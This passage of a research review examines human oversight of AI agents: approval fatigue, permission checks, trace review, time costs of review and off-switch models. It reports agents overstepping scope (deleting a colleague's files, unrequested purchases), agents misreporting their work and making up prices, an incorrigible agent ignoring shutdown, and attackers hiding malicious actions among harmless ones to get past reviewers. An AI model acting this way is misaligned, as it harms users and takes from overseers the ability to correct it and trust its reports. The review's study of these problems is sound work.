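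The reason is that each request uses up some of the attention available for later ones. If a request has a chance p of being dangerous, reviewing it stops p × r(ℓ) dangerous actions on average. But while attention is falling, it also lowers the chance of catching each later danger by 0.02. If D is the number of dangerous actions still to come in the queue, asking is worthwhile only when:

p × r(ℓ) > 0.02 × D

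If a request has a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous and the reviewer currently catches 80% of dangers, asking for approval has a 0.0008 chance of catching a danger. But if asking lowers the reviewer's later catch rate by two percentage points, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a dangerous request comes later, asking adds a 0.002 chance of missing that one, so it is safer not to ask.

An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the gate sent 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time. When the gate sent 26%, the same attack never worked. These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, so they show that more review can be less safe, but not how often that happens.

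### What 1,053 testers approved

In research published in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

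The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Humans blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that humans approved. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Human blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Human approved** | 800 | 110 |

If either the human or the automated check can block a command, together they stop 943 dangerous commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a human to the automated check raised the share caught by about half a percentage point. The humans caught 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. The opportunity for a human to improve on the AI, as defined earlier, was 0.6%, while cases where only the AI was right made up 76%. Letting either one block a command can't reduce the number of dangerous commands caught,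 but it takes the human's time and may block more harmless commands, which this test didn't measure.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many requests, most of them harmless. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

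Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low total. Testers who were still fresh approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all testers had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so shorter sessions or more breaks would not have closed a gap of 800.

Anthropic's records of ordinary use also suggest that people don't weigh each prompt. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Careful users would also approve most prompts, since most commands are harmless, so the stronger evidence is that many users have arranged not to be asked. About 48% of active users of the command-line version have set up standing permissions that let the agent run nearly any code, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined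 290 reports, 80 of which involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant damage such as deleting records from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

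That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the result depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 with auto mode. Serious harm would then turn up in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Users also choose their own mode, and people with riskier work may prefer to approve actions themselves.

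The experiment has limits. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, and a programmer whose own database was at risk would presumably read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for an automated check to catch. An earlier version of auto mode caught 83% of the 52 real cases of overstepping, where the danger depended on what the user had permitted. It seems safe to conclude that most people asked to approve a long run of commands will miss most of the dangerous ones, but the gap between human and machine would probably be smaller in real work.

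Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers are using), even though it has just reported a human catch rate of 13.6%. The advice makes sense if a person who reads three prompts a week, knowing that each could take down a live service, reads them far better than the testers did, but the study didn't test that.

### What the human does when an AI approves

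In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps. Users are no longer in the loop for most actions. They are on the loop if they watch the agent work. If they don't, they hear from it only after repeated refusals or when it has a question.

An automated check can only enforce limits that somebody has stated. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on requests written to leave limits out. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved the action.

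The researchers counted an action as out of scope if it touched anything that the benchmark's answer key didn't permit. The checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of permitted actions, respectively. In Codex and Qwen Code, the checks blocked permitted actions more often than out-of-scope ones, though the differences could be due to chance. Using a stronger model as the check didn't reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block.

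Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. A careful human reviewer with the same information would have had to guess too. The researchers also tested the checks with one added statement of the limits, such as that the agent could delete only a named user's files in a named project. With the statement, the checks approved 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 67% to 92% of the same actions without it, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents had the statement from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

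This is good evidence that a person can do more by stating limits at the start than by judging commands one at a time. It probably overstates how much real users would gain, because Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, and a real user would forget some. Stated limits also need enforcing. In one test, Codex's check approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

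People may also be reluctant to set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and reading private data.

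The group that approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while the group that set rules blocked 39.6%, even though it could forbid whole categories. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Yan added some people to the rules group later without random assignment, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the overreach was also arguably helpful. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that item, the group blocked about 68%.

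Even the lower figure is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, each describing in plain language what would happen, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers weren't looking for anything in particular and saw one dangerous command among dozens of technical ones. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but people can evidently refuse an agent when they get only a few requests and can understand them.

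Software can also infer the wrong preferences from people's answers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of request may be tired rather than content, so a permission system shouldn't treat those approvals as a lasting preference. They also suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a clerk who refuses to let an agent pay an invoice may be waiting for a delivery, or may want the agent never to pay that supplier.

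### Why attention and skill decay

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how the operator of an automated system gets less practice, and knows less about what the system is doing, as the system becomes more capable. The operator is then least prepared in the rare cases where the system needs help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents create the same problem, and that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight needs.

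One part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first decision of the day, so it may help explain why fresh testers approved so many dangerous commands. Knowing about the danger does not reliably protect people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in how AI works.

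*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, only slightly fewer than the 67% among other developers. Approving actions this way was more common among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the survey can't explain the gap, but warning staff about incidents looks unlikely to be enough to make them check actions closely.

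Reviewers' habits also change with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents for public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient toward all code. But the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't rule this out.

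The evidence that people lose skills is more mixed. The study of 19 colonoscopy doctors described earlier found a decline. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI, over 5,013 colonoscopies. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before.

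The trial was large enough to say something about the size of any loss. An odds ratio compares the odds of finding a growth after using AI with the odds before, so a value below 1 means a decline. The fall in the earlier study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, works out at:

(0.224 / 0.776) / (0.284 / 0.716) ≈ 0.73

In the Norwegian trial, the 95% range is 0.79 to 1.34 for the less experienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced ones. A loss as large as in the earlier study is therefore unlikely among these doctors, though a smaller one is possible. This comparison calls for caution because the two studies counted different kinds of growth, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after giving up the AI, and the AI had not helped the experienced doctors much, so they had little reason to depend on it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy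 training*, a study of six endoscopists, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that training with AI improved trainees' later work.

Using AI evidently doesn't always erode skill. But a doctor who uses an AI assistant during a colonoscopy still performs the whole examination, whereas a programmer who only approves an agent's commands no longer writes any. If skill depends on practice, the programmer's skills are at greater risk, and the comparison with colonoscopy may understate that risk.

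### Remedies for the overseer

Mitchell and her colleagues add that poor oversight can lead to worse oversight. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries, which will make later reviewers less careful. The researchers present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

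The people who build agents and the organisations that use them are each responsible for some of the remedies. Builders should ask for approval less often and at better points, by setting out what the agent may do alone and grouping related actions for review. For important decisions, the software could have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Organisations should plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate people between tasks, give them breaks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also avoid choosing reviewers who gain when the output is approved.

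One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already underway, which is much harder to follow. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be difficult. Yan's participants coped fairly well with short, clear requests, so better design may reduce how much people need to adapt.

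Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The reply is that this is partly true, but explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and don't help a reviewer who is tired after six hours of approving actions. Some evidence supports giving reviewers something concrete to inspect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who looked at the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, though careful people may be more likely both to inspect changes and to refuse risky actions.

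The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. This is a persuasive argument against removing oversight altogether, but a weaker one for having people approve individual commands, where Anthropic's automated check did far better than its testers, though it was far from perfect. A company could accept everything they say about human attention and still conclude that it should use that attention elsewhere.

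Few of these remedies have been tested on people who supervise agents. Reducing the number of decisions has received the most attention, and the results vary with the method. Automated checks and sandboxes spare people most prompts, but Yan's standing rules only cut prompts from 18 to about 11 and let more overreach through. When a rule is set to "ask", the person still has to make the decision later.

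Evidence from other settings supports having people commit to a view first. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), measures of this kind reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did, but three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They would also be hard to apply to hundreds of commands a day, since a reviewer would have to work out what the agent ought to do before each one. The ideas of rotating reviewers and having them practice without AI come from research on other kinds of work. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers of agents' code but didn't try it.

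Planted errors can measure attention, as Anthropic's study did by planting one in each session. It isn't yet known whether they also improve it. An accounts department could occasionally put an invoice with a false bank account into a clerk's queue, with software that cancels the payment if the clerk approves it. A clerk who catches half of these invoices would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so five straight misses would be a strong sign that the approval step isn't working. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to rate staff. Those ratings could be unfair, because a clerk who misses five false invoices may have too many real ones to read.

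## Reviewing plans, activity records and finished work

A clerk with too many approval requests to read could review the agent's work in larger pieces. The clerk could check the plan before the agent starts, the trace (the record of its actions and stated reasons) while it works, or the result at the end. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage with them.

### What each review can reveal

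Suppose a parent asks an agent how much the family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. The family has two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2. The agent plans to look up the prices, multiply and subtract.

| What the parent reviews | Errors that can show | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent intends to use a travel blog, or has misread the number of visits | The agent will fail to find the child's price and make one up |
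| Trace | The agent guessed the child's price, or used Monday's price for a weekend visit | The agent never opened a better source, or reported a step wrongly |
| Result | The answer leaves out one of the children | A guessed price sits inside a plausible total |

A later review covers more of what happened but leaves less opportunity to change it. The parent can correct a plan with one sentence, but a wrong result may mean starting the work again.

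People are also tempted to assume too much from each kind of review. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But a plan is a poor guide to how the agent will respond to anything it discovers along the way. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its results.

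### Magentic-UI, a system with all three

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that lets a person step in at each of these stages. An orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write code and handle files, and it can also assign steps to the user as another member of the team.

In one example, an employee wants to book a shuttle to work. If the request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question. It then proposes a short list of steps, which the employee can edit or comment on, and no work starts until the employee accepts the plan. Joint planning lets users add what they know. For example, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger might plan to search Amazon, when the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one.

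During the work, the orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the plan has failed, it proposes a new one for approval. The employee can pause the agent, take over its browser to pick a different seat, and hand the browser back. The agents can also ask the employee for help, but they are instructed to try everything else first.

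The developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Scrolling a page never needs approval and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy a ticket, so a language model is used to check whether each click needs the employee's approval.

Meanwhile, the employee can have another session summarise new research papers. A marker shows which session needs attention. When the booking is done, the employee can check it by opening the actions under each step or by asking follow-up questions.

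Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. It answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model given a human-written plan for each question. The agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agents gave none, and its plan often contained that answer. Those tasks could account for most of the gain. Magentic-UI scored 42.6% with a different simulated user that had no such plan but ran on a stronger model than the agents did.

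The researchers also had 12 people use the system for an hour, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetisers and working out the aquarium question. Participants often edited plans to add their preferences, though three found that the agent didn't act on their changes. Participants wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Only five said they would like to use the system frequently.

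### When changing the plan helps

A larger experiment tested whether people's involvement improves the outcome. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people supervise an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, exchanging currency and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The share of tasks that ended correctly was:

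| | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's plan stands** | 54% | 53% |
| **User can edit the plan** | 47% | 56% |

None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the averages combine opposite effects on different tasks. Three of the six plans started with a perfect score of 5 out of 5, and editing lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, people who could edit the perfect plan got the right alarms 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for those who couldn't.

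The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so the agent never completed both when people couldn't edit the plan. Letting people edit it raised success to between 10% and 13%, so most of them still didn't fix the problem.

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have revealed that error. People who could check each action got the right trip 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the others.

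He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Letting people edit didn't make their trust more accurate, and it made the work more demanding. As agents improve, fewer of their plans will have flaws to fix, so a reviewer who edits freely will have more chances to make a good plan worse.

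People added much more in *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024). In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, data analyses or the related-work section of a research paper. They could message the agent or edit the shared work at any time. Users preferred the joint result to what an agent produced alone for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections.

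The difference probably comes from who knew the goal. He and colleagues gave people somebody else's task with all its details written out, so they could only proofread. Shao and colleagues recruited people with relevant expertise or a practical need, who could tell the agent things their first request had left out, whereas the agent working alone had only that request. A better-written request might therefore have removed part of the advantage of joint work. People may also favour work they helped to make.

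The researchers found communication failures in 65% of the collaborative sessions, such as agents that gave no sign of progress or summarised their actions badly. When a language model played the user, teams often reached the 30-step limit before finishing. On travel planning, the basic collaborative version of the GPT-4o agent delivered a plan 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the agent working alone.

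It also matters when people can step in. In a smaller comparison, 20 professional travel planners and data analysts used two versions of the same agent. One version made them take turns with the agent, while the other let them redirect it as it worked. In both kinds of work, 70% preferred the version without turns.

When a plan assigns steps to several agents, changing one step can break the steps that depend on it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes software that displays the plan as a graph, with a box for each step and arrows showing which results each step needs. A user can select a few boxes and ask for a change to only those. The software then gives the planning model only the selected boxes and their required inputs and outputs, and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The study's 13 participants, all from one industrial research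 lab, combined written requests with direct edits to the graph.

### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first study draws on the pizza, appetiser and aquarium sessions. In the completed attempts, the person and agent together produced wrong results for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

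Most of the errors were small steps with large effects. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One found out because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching.

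A long trace makes such details hard to find, and even reading every line wouldn't be enough. In most of the faulty recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the section with the appetisers, and a trace doesn't list actions the agent didn't take. In the faulty pizza order, the user read and believed a log that recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A "citation" display gave a short written explanation with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests. Participants then judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

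| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but each display was tested on its own set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. The participants' reasons for their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

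A sensible process is weak evidence because wrong answers usually have one too. Looking up the prices, multiplying and subtracting is the right method whether or not one of the prices is a guess. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the chance that the answer is right is:

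0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The reviewer has learned almost nothing but may feel reassured. Suppose the reviewer then checks the child's price on the aquarium's website. If that price matches for 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a match raises the chance that the answer is right to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. The reviewer can learn more by checking one detail the answer depends on than by reading the whole outline of the work.

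In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement or an assumption led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace, and had about five minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48 (g = 0.18). The reported averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new design didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting right answers.

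People who found an error did so faster with the new design, in 230 seconds instead of 271 (g = −0.65). But the new design also left those who missed an error more confident in the wrong answer, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). The display may have encouraged this confidence by showing a green tick beside requirements that the agent wrongly reported it had met.

These results are uncertain because so few people took part. The 95% range for the gain in speed is −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no gain. The range for confidence is 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. The researchers also examined several such subgroups, so a borderline result is more likely to arise by chance. Even if each judgement were independent, recognising 13 of 24 errors would be compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. The new design could therefore have made people noticeably better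 or worse at catching errors without the study detecting it.

A study of twelve people can show that experienced users of agents sometimes believe a false log entry, or notice a dubious source and carry on, and how this happens, but not how often it happens elsewhere. Participants could use the web freely, and many of them did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Outside a study, few people would do that for a low-stakes question.

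### When checking the result saves time

If the reviewer has to redo the task to check it, the agent has saved no time. A simple formula shows when letting the agent try first is worthwhile. Let A be the agent's time, R the time to review its result, H the time a person needs to do the task alone, and s the share of results that are good enough. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time per task is:

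total = A + R + (1 − s) × H

Suppose a task takes a person 7 hours, review takes 1.8 hours, the agent succeeds 40% of the time, and its own working time is negligible:

total = 0 + 1.8 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.0 hours

The firm saves one hour per task even though the agent does only 40% of the tasks correctly. If s falls below (A + R) / H, which here is 1.8 / 7, or about 26%, the firm spends more time with the agent than without it.

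The formula comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work in 44 occupations. On 220 of its tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times faster than the expert, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every result and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the job took longer than without AI.

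The reviewer can also send failed work back to the agent instead of redoing it. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the reviewer never gives up, the average total time is (A + R) / s. For GPT-5, that is about 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster than the expert. Patwardhan and colleagues note that later attempts may go better because the reviewer can explain what was wrong. But a task the agent has already failed is more likely to be hard, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed.

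All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer misses a share m of them, the person redoes fewer tasks:

apparent total = A + R + (1 − s) × (1 − m) × H

If reviewers miss 11 of every 24 errors, as in the third trace study, the average time in the 7-hour example falls from 6.0 hours to about 4.1. The saving seems to grow from 1.0 hour to 2.9, but 27.5% of all tasks now go out with an unnoticed error, so a manager who measures only hours would rate a careless reviewer above a careful one.

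Errors that a quick review misses take time to repair later. If each one takes more than 7 hours, careful review would have taken less time overall. If each takes more than about 10.6 hours, the firm would have been better off without the agent.

The GDPval calculation leaves out this cost, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive. In a separate check of GPT-5's work that had been ranked below the human expert's, experts rated about 3% as catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or recommended fraud. The calculation also understates how hard it is to recognise bad work. The expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, even though they had an expert's version to compare with, which a reviewer at work usually lacks.

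In another respect, the formula underestimates the time AI saves. Work judged worse than an expert's can still be usable, and the experts rated only about 29% of such work from GPT-5 as bad or catastrophic. If a firm redid only the bad or catastrophic work, it would redo roughly 18% of tasks, and the average time per task would fall to about 185 minutes. A reviewer can also often correct a result without starting again.

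Recorded working times in *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which reused the 220 tasks, suggest that experts working with AI took about 23% less time than experts without it, including the time for writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The quality of their work didn't seem to suffer. The AI model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it did the unassisted experts' work. However, an AI judge made these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 results they checked.

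The same study reports that on tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the assisted experts, it finished in 84% less time. That figure excludes the time for human review, without which nobody would know on which tasks the model had matched the experts.

As agents improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time. In the 7-hour example, a 90% success rate reduces the total to 2.5 hours, of which 1.8 are review. Raising the success rate to 95% would save another 0.35 hours, while halving the review time would save 0.9, as long as the quicker review caught as many errors.

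## When an agent should stop and ask

Review would also take less time if the agent acted alone when it was sure what to do and left only the doubtful decisions to a person, which researchers call deferral. The agent chooses which decisions to send, so it won't send a mistake that it doesn't suspect. At an approval gate, a rule or a separate check makes that choice instead.

### The off-switch game

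*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a simple model of deferral, which comes from the debate over whether an AI system would let people switch it off. In the model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

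The robot knows only how likely the different values of U are, so acting is worth the average, E[U]. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever the action has some chance of being good and some chance of being harmful.

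Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice that is genuine with probability 0.8 and fraudulent with probability 0.2. Paying is worth +10 if the invoice is genuine and −30 if it is fraudulent (all values are invented).

act: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

stop: 0

ask a perfect human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Real people make mistakes. If the clerk decides wrongly at a rate e, for good and fraudulent invoices alike, then:

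ask = 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

This beats acting as long as e is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so even a rather unreliable clerk is worth asking. But people don't always err equally in both directions. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands in the experiment described earlier. If the clerk passes the same share of frauds and wrongly blocks 3% of good invoices, again as an illustration, asking yields:

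0.8 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 30 ≈ 2.6

That is only about 0.6 better than paying without asking, and the clerk's time may cost more than that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes mistakes, but they assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The chance that the human allows an action is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 5, the human would block about 12% of the good invoices but pass only one fraud in 400, and asking would still yield about 7.0. A clerk who has stopped reading approves frauds rather than blocking good invoices, so the model overestimates how well tired reviewers catch fraud.

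The case for asking also weakens as the agent's confidence rises. If the chance of fraud is 1% instead of 20%, paying at once yields 9.6 and asking a perfect human yields 9.9. Asking the clerk is then worthwhile only if the clerk's error rate is below 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The agent's confidence therefore needs to be accurate, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one gets little done.

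### Agents that are sure of the wrong thing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that the argument fails when the agent has been given the wrong goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models that includes the off-switch game, an agent learns what a person wants from what the person does. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which case applies and can advise the agent. But in one game out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent calculates the −50 as +54.

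The faulty agent is still uncertain, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no advice can change its choice. It ignores an instruction to shut down for the same reason. It meets the bad case in 5% of games, which lowers the human's average result by 2.5. The other games can't make up for that, since none is worth more than 2.

To ask when it should, an agent has to be uncertain and also take seriously the possibility that happens to be true. An agent that wonders only whether a payment is worth 5 or 10 has no reason to ask, even if the invoice is a fraud.

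Carey's partial remedy is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, so that the agent obeys regardless of what it expects to gain. In the example, this gives the human an average of 0.9 instead of a loss. But it fails if the agent can avoid receiving the instruction. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't solve this either. If the reward is large, the agent shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the agent would lose by shutting down, it will avoid the button for the slightest benefit.

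*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related limit. When an agent can tamper with its own rewards, maximising a single reward can't guarantee all five standard criteria for an agent that accepts correction. The paper proposes giving the agent several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety above the task, so that no task reward is large enough to outweigh safety. This wouldn't help if somebody made Carey's sign error in a safety reward. Carey would rather depend on one small component that people can verify. That is a good reason to enforce the most important approval gates in the software around the agent, regardless of the agent's judgement.

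Another objection is that the human may not know U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and only the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

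| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

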